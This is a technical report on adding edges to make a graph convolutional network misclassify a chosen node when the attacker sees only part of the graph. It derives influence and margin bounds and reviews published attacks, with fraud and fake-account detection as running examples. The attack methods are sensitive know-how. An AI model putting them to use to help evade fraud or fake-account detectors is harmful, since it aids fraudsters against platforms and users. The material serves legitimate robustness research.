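# Adding edges to attack a graph convolutional network when only part of the neighbourhood is visible

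## How a graph convolutional network classifies a node

A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and links between pairs of them, called edges. A node's neighbours are the nodes it shares an edge with, and its degree is the number of neighbours it has. In most graphs used in machine learning, each node also has a list of numbers, called its features, which might represent the words in a document or the age of an account. Node classification means predicting the class of every node when only some are labelled. A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a neural network that does this. Each layer updates every node's representation using a weighted combination of its own and its neighbours' representations, and the last layer outputs the class.

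A typical use is detecting fake accounts on social networks. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) surveys a setting in which accounts are nodes, mutual friendships are undirected edges and follows are directed edges. The features come from an account's profile (username, account age, picture) and its posts, and the label is either real or fake. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan include the graph because a fake account's operator can invent its profile and posts at will but needs the other party's consent to form a friendship, which makes an account's neighbourhood harder to forge than the account itself. However, according to the survey, some operators connect their accounts to as many real ones as they can in order to blend in.

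### One layer, two normalisations

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, designed the original GCN for undirected edges, and all edges below are also undirected. The network first gives every node an edge to itself, a self-loop, so that a node's own features count along with its neighbours'. The set $\tilde N(i)$ contains node $i$ and its neighbours, and its size $\tilde d_i$ is the degree of $i$ plus one. The representation of node $i$ after $l$ layers is $h_i^{(l)}$, starting from its features, $h_i^{(0)} = x_i$.

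A layer then combines the representations in $\tilde N(i)$, multiplies the result by a matrix of weights $W^{(l)}$ that training has fixed and that all nodes share, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The usual choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The normalisation is the rule that scales each neighbour's contribution by node degrees. Under mean normalisation the layer takes a plain average:

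$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \in \tilde N(i)} \frac{1}{\tilde d_i}\, h_j^{(l)} W^{(l)}\Big)$$

Under symmetric normalisation, which is the one Kipf and Welling used, the neighbour's degree enters as well:

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \in \tilde N(i)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i\, \tilde d_j}}\, h_j^{(l)} W^{(l)}\Big)$$

For a node with three neighbours, $\tilde d_i = 4$, and the mean gives each neighbour a weight of 0.25. The symmetric rule gives a neighbour with 99 edges a weight of $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 100} = 0.05$, and a neighbour with no other edge $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 2} \approx 0.35$. Well-connected neighbours therefore count for less under the symmetric rule, and the weights no longer have to sum to one. Both rules have the receiver's own degree in the denominator, so each new edge at a node shrinks the weights of its existing edges. Dilution, the attack this text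 is about, is based on this effect.

The choice of normalisation can greatly affect what the network detects. If all nodes have identical features, averaging leaves them indistinguishable, whereas symmetric weights preserve some information about their degrees. *Demystifying MPNNs* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studies the wider family of message-passing networks that includes the GCN, measured this on Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages, using a related model for directed graphs. With every feature set to 1, accuracy was 23.0% with mean normalisation and 77.9% with symmetric normalisation. With the original features, it was 80.0% and 79.4%. The large gap is therefore limited to extreme cases, but a result derived for one normalisation may not hold for the other.

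A single matrix equation can describe a layer for all nodes. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere, let $\tilde A = A + I$ be $A$ with self-loops, and let $\tilde D$ be the diagonal matrix of the $\tilde d_i$. The normalised adjacency matrix $\hat A$ is $\tilde D^{-1}\tilde A$ for the mean and $\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A \tilde D^{-1/2}$ for the symmetric rule. A layer is then $H^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A H^{(l)} W^{(l)})$, where row $i$ of $H^{(l)}$ is the representation of node $i$. The last layer replaces the ReLU with a softmax, which turns the class scores into probabilities without changing their order.

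### Several layers and the linearised network

One layer brings in information from nodes one hop, or one edge, away. The second layer extends this to two hops, because the neighbours' representations already include information from their own neighbours. After $L$ layers, only the features of nodes within $L$ hops of the target can affect its output. These nodes are the target's receptive field. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, treats this limit as a hard bound on what any network of this kind can compute.

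In practice $L$ is small. Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three layers. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) write in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* that two layers remain the most common choice. They attribute this to over-smoothing, where too many rounds of averaging make the representations of different nodes too similar to classify.

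Self-loops let a network of $k$ layers gather information from nodes at every distance from 0 to $k$, because a path can stay at a node for a step. Jiang and colleagues show that without self-loops, the network gathers information only along paths of exactly $k$ edges. In a two-layer network, a direct neighbour would then contribute nothing to the target unless the two had a neighbour in common.

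The ReLU between the layers makes exact statements about the output difficult. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, suspected that it was not doing much anyway, and that most of the benefit came from the averaging. They removed it. Without the nonlinear step the layers collapse, since the weight matrices multiply into a single matrix $W$ and the averaging steps into a power of $\hat A$:

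$$\text{scores} = \hat A^L X W$$

This is the linearised GCN, where $X$ is the matrix of all features. Wu and colleagues found it about as accurate as the full GCN on citation and social-network benchmarks, which supports their suspicion for such data, though not for every graph.

The linearised network is convenient for studying attacks because the edges appear only in $\hat A^L$, separate from everything else. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) used the two-layer version in place of the real network to search for damaging changes, and Mafi and colleagues still use the $L$-layer version in the same way.

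The influence of node $j$ on target $t$ is the entry of $\hat A^L$ in row $t$ and column $j$, which is the weight of $j$'s features in $t$'s scores. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, give a definition that also covers networks that keep the ReLU. They sum the absolute values of the derivatives of the target's final representation with respect to $j$'s input features, then divide by the total over all nodes. For the linearised network, this gives row $t$ of $\hat A^L$, rescaled to sum to one.

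Xu and colleagues also prove that, under mean normalisation, the influence of node $j$ on the target is the probability that a random walk of $L$ steps from the target ends at $j$. At each step, the walk moves to a neighbour or stays put, with equal probability for each option. For a network with ReLU, the theorem holds only in expectation and assumes that every path through the network is active with the same probability, which is not exactly true of any trained network. The influence maps they drew for trained GCNs looked close to the random-walk ones, so the approximation seems serviceable. Still, influences computed from $\hat A^L$ are exact only for the linearised network and approximate for the real one.

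### Margin, homophily and the usual test graphs

Let $y$ be the correct class of the target and $s_c$ its score for class $c$. The margin is the score of the correct class minus that of the strongest other class:

$$m = s_y - \max_{c \neq y} s_c$$

A negative margin is a misclassification. Zügner and colleagues' attack maximises the same difference with its sign reversed. In the linearised network, the lead of $y$ over any one rival class $c$ is a weighted sum with one term per node:

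$$s_y - s_c = \sum_j [\hat A^L]_{tj}\, z_j, \qquad z_j = (x_j W)_y - (x_j W)_c$$

The number $z_j$ measures how strongly the features of node $j$ favour $y$ over $c$. It depends on the features and the trained weights, not the edges. An attacker who changes edges after training can alter only the weights $[\hat A^L]_{tj}$ in the formula.

Averaging over neighbours helps only if the neighbours are informative. They usually are because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. A paper on genetics, for example, mostly cites other papers on genetics. Jiang and colleagues point out that even if a paper's own abstract has few telling words, the words of the papers around it supply the missing information. In Kipf and Welling's experiments on Cora, a graph of research papers and their citations, a neural network using the features alone reached 55.1% accuracy, while the GCN reached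 81.5%. On Citeseer, another citation graph, the figures were 46.5% and 70.3%. Bahi notes that the approach works poorly where homophily fails, as with a fake account that has many real friends.

Cora and Citeseer are also the usual test data for attacks. In the version that Kipf and Welling used, Cora has 2,708 papers in 7 classes with 5,429 links, and Citeseer has 3,327 papers in 6 classes with 4,732 links. The features record which words a paper contains. Both graphs are sparse, with an average degree of about 4 in Cora and a little under 3 in Citeseer, so adding a few edges changes a typical node's neighbourhood considerably. Some papers use other versions of these datasets. Zügner and colleagues used Cora-ML, which has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, and only the largest connected part of Citeseer, which has 2,110 nodes.

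Bahi describes the citation graphs as now too small to distinguish good models from better ones. Researchers who study attacks, including Mafi and colleagues, still use them, presumably so they can compare their results with earlier ones. Results from these graphs are weak evidence about a social network with millions of accounts.

### Terms for attacks

In this report, an attack is a deliberate change to the graph meant to make the network misclassify one chosen node, the target. A structural attack changes edges but not features, and its budget is the largest number of edges the attacker may change. A direct attack changes edges at the target, while an indirect attack changes only edges elsewhere. Zügner and colleagues call an attack that works only through other nodes an influencer attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a direct structural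 attack on credit scoring, in which a fraudster fakes connections to several customers with high credit scores to evade the detector.

An attacker can change the graph after training, when $W$ is fixed (evasion), or before training, which also changes $W$ (poisoning). Zügner and colleagues consider poisoning more realistic for data such as Cora, because the labelled and unlabelled nodes are in one graph and the owner trains on all of it. Evasion is easier to analyse because the numbers $z_j$ do not change.

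Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In the classification by Jin and colleagues, a white-box attacker has the trained weights, the training data and the labels. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor the training labels, and can only query the network for its outputs. A gray-box attacker is between the two, and might have the training labels and use them to train a substitute model. These categories mostly describe knowledge of the model. Even Jin and colleagues' black-box attacker has the complete adjacency matrix and all the features, so the classification does not capture the disadvantage of seeing only part of the graph.

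### The example graph

The running example is a small graph. The target $t$ has three neighbours, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with no edges between them. Each of these has three other neighbours that the attacker cannot see, and these nine nodes have no other edges. The network has two layers, so all thirteen nodes are in the receptive field of $t$.

With self-loops, $\tilde d_t = 4$, because $t$ averages over itself, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Similarly, $\tilde d_a = \tilde d_b = \tilde d_c = 5$, because each of these nodes averages over itself, $t$ and its three unseen neighbours. Under mean normalisation, a node's influence on $t$ is the probability that a two-step random walk from $t$ ends at that node. The first step goes to $t$, $a$, $b$ or $c$ with probability 1/4 each.

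- The walk ends at $t$ if it stays there twice, or if it goes to one of the three neighbours and comes back: $\frac14 \cdot \frac14 + 3 \cdot \frac14 \cdot \frac15 = 0.0625 + 0.15 = 0.2125$.
- It ends at $a$ if it waits at $t$ and then moves, or moves and then waits: $\frac14 \cdot \frac14 + \frac14 \cdot \frac15 = 0.1125$. For $a$, $b$ and $c$ together that makes 0.3375.
- It ends at a particular unseen node only by way of that node's one neighbour: $\frac14 \cdot \frac15 = 0.05$. The nine together have 0.45.

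The three figures add up to one. The unobserved share is the part of the total influence that comes from unobserved nodes, and here it is 45%. Each unobserved node has less than half the influence of $a$, but there are nine of them. Without self-loops, the unobserved share would be 75%, $t$ would have an influence of 0.25, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ would have none.

Symmetric normalisation multiplies node $j$'s influence on node $t$ under the mean by $\sqrt{\tilde d_t / \tilde d_j}$. This favours nodes of low degree, and the unseen nodes have the lowest degree in the graph.

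| Nodes | Influence, mean | Influence, symmetric | Share of total, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 0.2125 | 0.2125 | 18.5% |
| $a$, $b$, $c$ together | 0.3375 | 0.3019 | 26.2% |
| Nine unseen nodes together | 0.4500 | 0.6364 | 55.3% |
| Total | 1.0000 | 1.1508 | 100% |

The higher figure depends on the unseen nodes having no other edges. If each had three more, to nodes further out, their combined influence under the symmetric rule would fall from 0.6364 to 0.4025, and the unobserved share would fall to about 44%. Under the mean, the unobserved share would remain at exactly 45%, because a sender's degree does not affect the final step of the walk. An attacker facing a symmetric network is therefore unsure about the weights of the unseen nodes as well as their features.

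## What an attacker knows who sees only part of the graph

To predict the target's lead over a rival class in the linearised network, an attacker needs each node's influence and its $z_j$, which measures how strongly the node's features favour the correct class. An attacker who sees only part of the graph may lack some influences, some $z_j$, or both.

### What each limit leaves unknown

Researchers have restricted attackers in at least five ways, and they tend to use words like "partial" and "limited" for all of them.

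| What the attacker lacks | Influences | The numbers $z_j$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of anything beyond a fixed radius | Uncertain wherever a degree is out of sight | Unknown for nodes outside the radius |
| Some feature entries | Known | Approximate for the affected nodes |
| All features of some nodes, but no edges | Known | Unknown for those nodes |
| Access to some nodes | Known | Known |
| The model | Known if the attacker guesses the depth and normalisation | Unknown for every node |

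Limited access differs from limited knowledge. An attacker may see everything about a celebrity's account and still be unable to change it. The attacker then has fewer possible edges to add, but can predict their effects just as well.

Not knowing the model is a different problem, because it makes $z_j$ uncertain for every node, including the target's own neighbours. The calculations below assume that the attacker has $W$ or the weights of a close enough substitute model.

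### Whether the attacker knows the neighbours' degrees

A "one-hop" view can mean that the attacker sees only the target's edges, or that the attacker also knows how many edges each neighbour has, but not where they lead. The difference is important because a neighbour's degree determines how its influence is divided between itself, the target and the nodes the attacker cannot see.

Suppose the attacker sees all the target's neighbours, and let $h_i$ be the number of unobserved nodes next to neighbour $i$. In a two-layer network with mean normalisation, the unobserved share is the probability that a two-step walk goes to a neighbour and then on to an unobserved node:

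$$u = \frac{1}{\tilde d_t} \sum_{i \in N(t)} \frac{h_i}{\tilde d_i}$$

Here $N(t)$ is the set of the target's neighbours, excluding the target. In the running example the formula gives $\frac14 \cdot 3 \cdot \frac35 = 0.45$, as before. It contains only counts, so an attacker who knows that $a$, $b$ and $c$ each have three other neighbours can compute the unobserved share without knowing which nodes those neighbours are.

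Without the degrees, each fraction $h_i/\tilde d_i$ could be anything from 0 to almost 1, so the attacker knows only that the unobserved share lies between 0 and 75%. Even the influence of the target's own features is uncertain by a factor of seven. It is 0.4375 if $a$, $b$ and $c$ have no other neighbours, and approaches 0.0625 if they have very many.

Under symmetric normalisation, an unobserved node's influence also depends on its own degree, but the attacker can still bound it from above. Every unobserved node in the receptive field has at least one edge, so $\tilde d_j \geq 2$. In the example, symmetric normalisation can therefore raise such a node's influence by a factor of at most $\sqrt{4/2} \approx 1.41$ relative to mean aggregation. The nine unobserved nodes each have only one edge, so they reach this bound, and their combined influence of 0.6364 is the largest that an attacker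 who knows the neighbours' degrees would have to allow for.

### The unobserved part as an interval

Let $O$ be the observed nodes and $U$ the unobserved ones, and write $\pi_j$ for the influence $[\hat A^L]_{tj}$. The lead of the correct class $y$ over a rival $c$ then splits into two parts:

$$s_y - s_c = \sum_{j \in O} \pi_j z_j + \sum_{j \in U} \pi_j z_j$$

The attacker can compute the first sum. The second is unknown, but it cannot be arbitrarily large if the features are bounded. Zügner and colleagues use binary features, where a 1 means that a paper contains a certain word. Let $\delta_k = W_{ky} - W_{kc}$ be the amount that word $k$ adds to the lead. Then $z_j$ is the sum of $\delta_k$ over the words in document $j$. It is lowest when the document contains every word with a negative $\delta_k$ and no others, and highest in the opposite case. Call these extremes $z^-$ and $z^+$. If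 $u$ is the total influence of the unobserved nodes, the lead must satisfy

$$\sum_{j \in O} \pi_j z_j + u z^- \;\leq\; s_y - s_c \;\leq\; \sum_{j \in O} \pi_j z_j + u z^+$$

The width of the interval is $u(z^+ - z^-)$, which is proportional to $u$, so dilution helps an attacker who cannot see everything. The same inequality holds under symmetric normalisation, but $u$ is then a total weight rather than a fraction.

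For example, let every $z_j$ lie between −1 and 1, let the target have $z_t = 0.6$, and let $a$, $b$ and $c$ have 0.4 each. With mean normalisation, the observed part is $0.2125 \cdot 0.6 + 0.3375 \cdot 0.4 = 0.2625$. The unobserved part can be anything from −0.45 to 0.45, so the lead is between −0.1875 and 0.7125. The attacker therefore cannot be sure that the network classifies the target correctly before any edges are added. If the neighbours' degrees are also unknown, the interval must cover every possible degree and widens to about −0.64 to 0.86.

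These extremes are very pessimistic, since no real paper contains every word that points to one class, but a few extra facts narrow them. If the attacker knows that no document has more than 50 of the listed words, then $z^-$ is the sum of only the 50 most negative $\delta_k$. If the network's owner rescales each node's features to sum to one, $z_j$ becomes a weighted average of the $\delta_k$, so it lies between the smallest and largest of them. If only entry $k$ of a visible node is missing, the uncertainty is $\pi_j |\delta_k|$.

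With more than two classes, the attacker needs an interval for the margin against each rival class. The smallest lower end is the exact lower limit of the overall margin. The smallest upper end is a valid upper limit, but the overall margin may be unable to reach it, because the same unseen features would have to give the largest margin against every rival at once.

An attacker could also guess. Under homophily, the unseen neighbours of $a$ probably belong to the same class as $a$, so their $z_j$ are probably positive. This guess gives a single likely value, but an attacker who wants to be certain that added edges will change the class needs the interval.

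Querying the model can make up for much of what the attacker cannot see. If the model returns scores, the attacker can find the unobserved part by subtracting the observed part from the reported lead. In the example, a reply of 0.3975 would mean that the nine unseen nodes contribute 0.135 in total. Probabilities work equally well, because the difference between the logarithms of two softmax outputs equals the difference between the two scores. If the model returns only the predicted class, the attacker learns only whether the margin is positive.

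### Attacks with a limited view of the graph

The earliest evidence comes from Zügner and colleagues in 2018. When their attacker could see all of Cora-ML and change both features and edges, direct attacks cut the share of targets that a GCN classified correctly from 90% to 1%. Influencer attacks, made through five of the target's neighbours, cut it to 67%. They then limited the attacker to a subgraph, built outward from the target one hop at a time until it reached a chosen size. The attacker trained a substitute model on this subgraph and chose the changes there. Zügner and colleagues then trained the GCN on the full graph with those changes, so this was a poisoning attack.

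Direct attacks remained strong when the attacker could see 10% of the graph, though they needed more changes than with full knowledge. Influencer attacks needed even more changes, and the attacker had to see about 75% of the graph. Zügner and colleagues show the success rates only in a plot, so it is hard to say exactly how much the limited view lowered them.

The result is also weaker evidence about unseen neighbours than it appears. Ten percent of Cora-ML is 281 nodes, and the average node has between five and six neighbours. For a typical target, the 281 nearest nodes probably include its entire two-hop receptive field. If so, none of that field is hidden, and the attacker mostly loses distant nodes to connect to and training data for the substitute model. That could explain why influencer attacks suffered more. An edge further from the target has a smaller effect, so the attacker presumably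 has to choose it more carefully.

*Cluster Attack* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2021) restricts the view much more. The attacker sees only the features and connections of the chosen victims and their direct neighbours in the original graph. The attacker creates four fake nodes, designs their features and gives each victim one edge to one of them. The model is unknown, but the attacker can query it for scores.

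On Cora, the attack succeeded for 99% of victims when there were three, and for 72% when ten victims had to share the four fake nodes. On Citeseer the figures were 100% and 70%. These rates are high for one edge per victim, especially since the attacker had to produce a chosen wrong class. But the attack took many queries. The attacker could use one per feature for each victim and each fake node, or about 20,000 for ten victims on Cora. Wang and colleagues found that the attack still worked well with 40% of its usual queries.

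Success was much lower on larger and denser graphs, even though any wrong class counted as a success there. With twelve victims, the success rate was 67% on ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph where the average node has about 14 neighbours, and 15% on Reddit, where it has about 100. This is consistent with the formula, since one new edge among a hundred has little weight, but the two graphs also differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues did not compare their attack with a version that uses the whole graph, so their results do not show how much the partial view reduced success. The reduction may have been small, because the model's outputs already include the contribution of the unseen nodes.

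*Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) does not let the attacker make queries either. It attacks networks for heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of node, such as papers and authors. For each target, the attacker knows the target's edges and true class, the features of its neighbours, and a list of nodes it could connect to, with their features. The attacker cannot see the neighbours' other edges or the candidates' degrees. In this strict one-hop view, even the influence of observed nodes is uncertain.

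The attacker trains a substitute model on the visible part of the graph and uses it to choose which edges to rewire. Each rewiring removes one of the target's edges and adds another of the same type. Gao and colleagues prove that adding layers to the substitute gives it no information from outside the visible part. They tested the attack on five network designs and three datasets. With up to three rewirings, the attacker changed the predicted class of 74–84% of the correctly classified targets on ACM (research papers), 67–73% on DBLP (authors) and 54–70% on IMDB (films).

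Compared with attacks that were designed for wider access and made the same number of edge changes, Blackknife had the highest average success in 41 of 45 settings. Against one network on ACM, for instance, it reached 84%, while HGAttack, which requires the full graph structure, reached 41%. Against another, HGAttack reached 95% and Blackknife 76%. Because the algorithms differ, the comparison shows that a one-hop attacker can do well, but not how much a wider view would help the same attacker.

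The comparison with random rewiring is more informative. Against the network HGT, choosing edges with the substitute raised the success rate by 53 percentage points on ACM, 28 on DBLP and 24 on IMDB. Random rewiring must therefore have succeeded in roughly 32–41% of cases, and the local information accounts for the remaining successes.

This may not apply to dilution, for two reasons. First, the attacker sees more than "one hop" suggests. Gao and colleagues attack 10% of all papers, authors or films and train one substitute model on all their neighbourhoods and true classes. A fraudster with a single account would have far less data. Second, rewiring leaves the target's degree unchanged, so the attack works by replacing informative neighbours with misleading ones rather than by making the unseen nodes count for less.

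### Attacks with missing features

*RIDA* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies the reverse situation, where the attacker sees every edge but not every feature. The attacker changes 5% of the edges before training to lower accuracy on the whole graph. RIDA's substitute fills in missing features with information from nodes up to 16 hops away, which is possible only because the attacker can see from the edges which nodes are close.

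The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a GCN lost on Cora, from a starting accuracy of 83.4%. It compares RIDA with A-Meta-Self, an older attack that assumes complete data. The third column is the product of the first two.

| Nodes with gaps | Features missing at each | All features missing | Loss, RIDA | Loss, A-Meta-Self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 7% | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 2.5 | 1.8 |
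| 70% | 30% | 21% | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 30% | 27% | 3.2 | 0.8 |

Between the lightest and heaviest gaps, A-Meta-Self lost about 70% of its effect on Cora, while RIDA lost 15%. RIDA lost 25% and 33% on the other two citation graphs. Not all the older attacks weakened as much as A-Meta-Self. Meta-Self, a close relative, reduced the GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML by 3.8 points with the lightest gaps and 3.3 with the heaviest. Many of these differences are under one point and the order is not entirely regular, so some may be noise.

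When Yu and colleagues remove up to 30% of the features at each node, the loss seems manageable for an attacker who sees all the edges. In the running example, however, the attacker sees none of an unobserved node's features and does not know what lies around it either.

### Attacks with limited access

Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, let the attacker see the whole graph but not the model's weights or predictions. The attacker may alter only 1% of the nodes, and none of the best-connected ones. The attack adds the same small change to the features of each chosen node and does not change the edges, but the attacker still has to judge which nodes have the most influence.

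Ma and colleagues' method relies on the random-walk result described earlier. A node's total influence is the sum of its influences on every other node, which the attacker can compute from the edges alone. They rank nodes by a version of this score that avoids choosing several nodes with overlapping effects. They computed the score with four random-walk steps even though the GCN had two layers, and found that the number of steps made little difference. An attacker who does not know the network's depth is therefore at little disadvantage, at least in this kind of attack.

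Ma and colleagues measured how much a restriction weakens the attack by running it with two limits. When they ruled out the best-connected 10% of nodes, the GCN's accuracy fell by 7.1 points on Cora, 10.0 on Citeseer and 8.4 on Pubmed, a third citation graph. When they ruled out 30%, it fell by 4.9, 7.3 and 5.4 points. The tighter limit reduced the damage by between a quarter and a little over a third.

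The model was not completely hidden in these tests, because Ma and colleagues used its gradients, averaged over all nodes, to decide which 2% of the features to alter and in which direction. They argue that a real attacker would know this from experience with the subject. That is plausible for spam, where some words are obvious signs, but less so for features with no clear meaning.

### Which views are realistic

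Researchers disagree about how much of a social network an attacker can see. Ma and colleagues assume that the graph is usually exposed but that attackers can alter only a few accounts, such as bots they control, and not a celebrity's. Wang and colleagues consider it usually impossible to observe all of a large network. Both can be true of the same platform if anyone can open a single friend list but no outsider can collect them all. Yu and colleagues add that users hide details such as their age, health and finances. A profile may still show the number of friends when the friend list is private. An attacker would then know the neighbours' degrees but not who their friends are, as in the running example.

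A bank's payment graph is probably the hardest for an attacker to observe. A customer knows their own payments but has little idea how many other people the recipients deal with, so the unobserved share is uncertain. The bank is also more likely to return a decision than a score. Gao and colleagues' strict one-hop view without queries is the closest match to this situation, although a fraudster would rarely know the features of all their neighbours, let alone the true classes of a tenth of the bank's customers.

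Citation graphs are at the other extreme, because the papers, their references and their abstracts are public, and only the model might be secret. Hiding part of such a graph is done only for experiments, yet citation graphs supplied all the test data for the limited-knowledge experiment of Zügner and colleagues, for RIDA and for the attacks by Ma and colleagues. Of these tests, only the one by Wang and colleagues on Reddit used data from a social platform, and it gave their lowest success rates.

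## How added edges reduce the weight of unseen nodes

No published paper appears to propose dilution as an attack in its own right, so the results below come from the GCN's formula. The available experiments are all on related attacks and test only parts of these results.

Two recent attacks are similar to this one. The one-hop attack by Gao and colleagues, described earlier, keeps the target's degree unchanged, so the neighbours that remain lose no weight. In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026), the attacker controls some of an organisation's computers and wants a detector to miss their malicious traffic. The attacker has no access to the detector's training data or predictions, and opens ordinary connections from the compromised computers to random ones. Each connection adds a benign edge to the graph. These edges could reduce the weight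 of the others, although this detector classifies communications rather than nodes. An attacker who connects at random also does not know what the new neighbours are connected to, which determines whether the unobserved share falls or rises.

### Influence as a random walk

Xu and colleagues prove the random-walk result described earlier by following information along paths from node $j$ to target $t$, with one step per layer. The derivative of the target's final representation with respect to $j$'s features is the sum of the contributions of all these paths. Along a path, each node that receives the information divides it by its own $\tilde d$, each layer multiplies it by a weight matrix, and each ReLU passes it on or blocks it.

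Xu and colleagues assume that every path is open with the same probability $\rho$. If $v_0, v_1, \dots, v_L$ are the nodes on a path from $t$ to $j$, and $W$ is the product of the weight matrices, the expected derivative is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t^{(L)}}{\partial x_j}\right] = \rho\, W \sum_{\text{paths}}\; \prod_{l=0}^{L-1} \frac{1}{\tilde d_{v_l}}$$

The sum equals the random-walk probability, because a walk at node $v$ takes each of its $\tilde d_v$ options with probability $1/\tilde d_v$. The factor $\rho W$ is the same for every $j$, so it cancels when the influences are rescaled to sum to one.

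In a trained network, whether a ReLU passes a signal on depends on the node's representation, so some paths are open more often than others. An attack makes this worse because new edges change the representations of the nodes they touch, which can close paths that were open before. New neighbours with unusual features probably do this most. The last step of the proof is also rather loose, because the influence score adds up absolute values, and the average of an absolute value is generally not the absolute value of the average.

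The similarity of the influence maps mentioned earlier is therefore the best support for using the theorem on real networks. But Xu and colleagues warn that the maps of trained GCNs may differ from the random-walk maps at nodes of very high degree, because the trained networks used symmetric normalisation. None of these problems affects the linearised network.

The walk has to start at the target. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Zhan and Pei, 2021) restates the theorem with the start and end swapped, which gives different numbers unless the two nodes have the same degree. In the running example, a two-step walk from $t$ ends at a given unseen node with probability 0.05, but a walk from that node ends at $t$ with probability $\frac12 \cdot \frac15 = 0.1$. The swapped version would therefore double the total weight of the nine unseen nodes from 0.45 to 0.9.

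### The unobserved share under mean normalisation

For a two-layer network and an attacker who sees all of the target's neighbours, a shorter notation simplifies the earlier formula for the unobserved share. Let $n = \tilde d_t$ be the target's degree plus one, let $q_i = h_i/\tilde d_i$ be the chance that a single step from neighbour $i$ leads to an unobserved node, and let $S$ be the sum of $q_i$ over the target's neighbours. Then

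$$u = \frac{S}{n}$$

Now the attacker adds $m$ edges from $t$ to observed nodes that were not its neighbours. The chances $q_i$ of the old neighbours do not change, because their own edges stay the same. Let $S'$ be the sum of the same chances over the new neighbours, counting the new edge in their degrees. The share becomes

$$u' = \frac{S + S'}{n + m}$$

This is smaller than $S/n$ exactly when $S'/m < S/n$, that is, when the new neighbours lead to unobserved nodes less often, on average, than the walk from the target did before.

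In the example, $S = 3 \cdot 0.6 = 1.8$ and $n = 4$. If the attacker links $t$ to nodes whose neighbours are all observed, $S' = 0$ and only the denominator grows. The share falls from 0.45 to 0.36 with one edge, 0.30 with two, 0.257 with three and 0.225 with four, so each edge reduces it by less than the one before.

To meet the condition, new neighbours must lead to an unobserved node with probability below 0.45, although the old neighbours $a$, $b$ and $c$ each do so with probability 0.6. The threshold is lower because the target's self-loop counts as one of the $n$ options for the walk's first step and never leads to an unobserved node. If the attacker links $t$ to another node just like $a$, with three unseen neighbours, the share rises to $2.4/5 = 0.48$. Adding more such neighbours would bring it closer to 0.6.

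Halving the share takes $n$ new edges to nodes with fully observed surroundings, so the number needed grows with the target's degree. A typical paper in Cora, with about four neighbours, would need five new edges, and an average node in the Reddit graph described earlier would need about a hundred.

An attacker can guarantee a reduction without knowing the old neighbours' degrees, but has to see the new neighbours' own edges. Each $q_i$ is below 1, so the share in the example starts below $3/4$, and four edges to nodes with fully observed surroundings lower this limit to $3/8$. If the new neighbours' edges are hidden, each new neighbour might lead almost entirely to unobserved nodes, and the share after four edges could be as high as $(1.8 + 4)/8 = 0.725$. Gao and colleagues' attacker, who has a list of possible new neighbours but not their degrees, could not rule this out.

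Accounts created by the attacker avoid the problem, because the attacker knows all their edges. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, show that an attacker can replace any added edge between $u$ and $v$ with a fake node linked to both, with features chosen to have the same effect on $u$'s prediction. The attacker can then adjust those features to do more damage. For a fixed linearised network, they prove that the best attack with fake nodes is at least as harmful as the best attack that modifies the existing graph, and needs no larger a budget. Their theorem assumes that the network has no defence, and their experiments show that simple defences are effective because the fake nodes have unusual features. On a platform where friendships need consent, the target would also have to accept every fake account.

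The attacker can also add edges between the neighbours of $t$ instead of at $t$ itself. Joining $a$, $b$ and $c$ to each other takes three edges and raises $\tilde d$ from 5 to 7 for each of them. The chance of stepping from each to an unseen node falls from $3/5$ to $3/7$, and the share falls to $\frac14 \cdot 3 \cdot \frac37 = 0.321$. This is less effective than adding three edges at $t$, which reduces the share to 0.257.

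### Why symmetric normalisation changes the ranking

Under symmetric normalisation, Xu and colleagues' path weights change slightly. The degrees of the nodes in the middle of a path count in full, but those of the two end nodes count only through their square roots. In a two-layer network, a path from $t$ through neighbour $i$ to an unseen node $j$ has the weight

$$\frac{1}{\tilde d_i \sqrt{\tilde d_t\, \tilde d_j}}$$

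compared with $1/(\tilde d_t\, \tilde d_i)$ under the mean. Xu and colleagues call the difference small, especially when the two end nodes have similar degrees. It is not negligible in the example, where $\tilde d_t = 4$ and $\tilde d_j = 2$, and where the unobserved share is 0.55 rather than 0.45.

The table shows how the options compare. It assumes that the new neighbours of $t$ have no other edges.

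| Added edges | Unobserved share, mean | Unobserved weight, symmetric | Total weight, symmetric | Unobserved share, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.450 | 0.636 | 1.151 | 0.553 |
| Three from $t$ to new neighbours | 0.257 | 0.481 | 1.491 | 0.323 |
| Three joining $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 0.321 | 0.455 | 1.009 | 0.451 |
| Four from $t$ to new neighbours | 0.225 | 0.450 | 1.570 | 0.287 |

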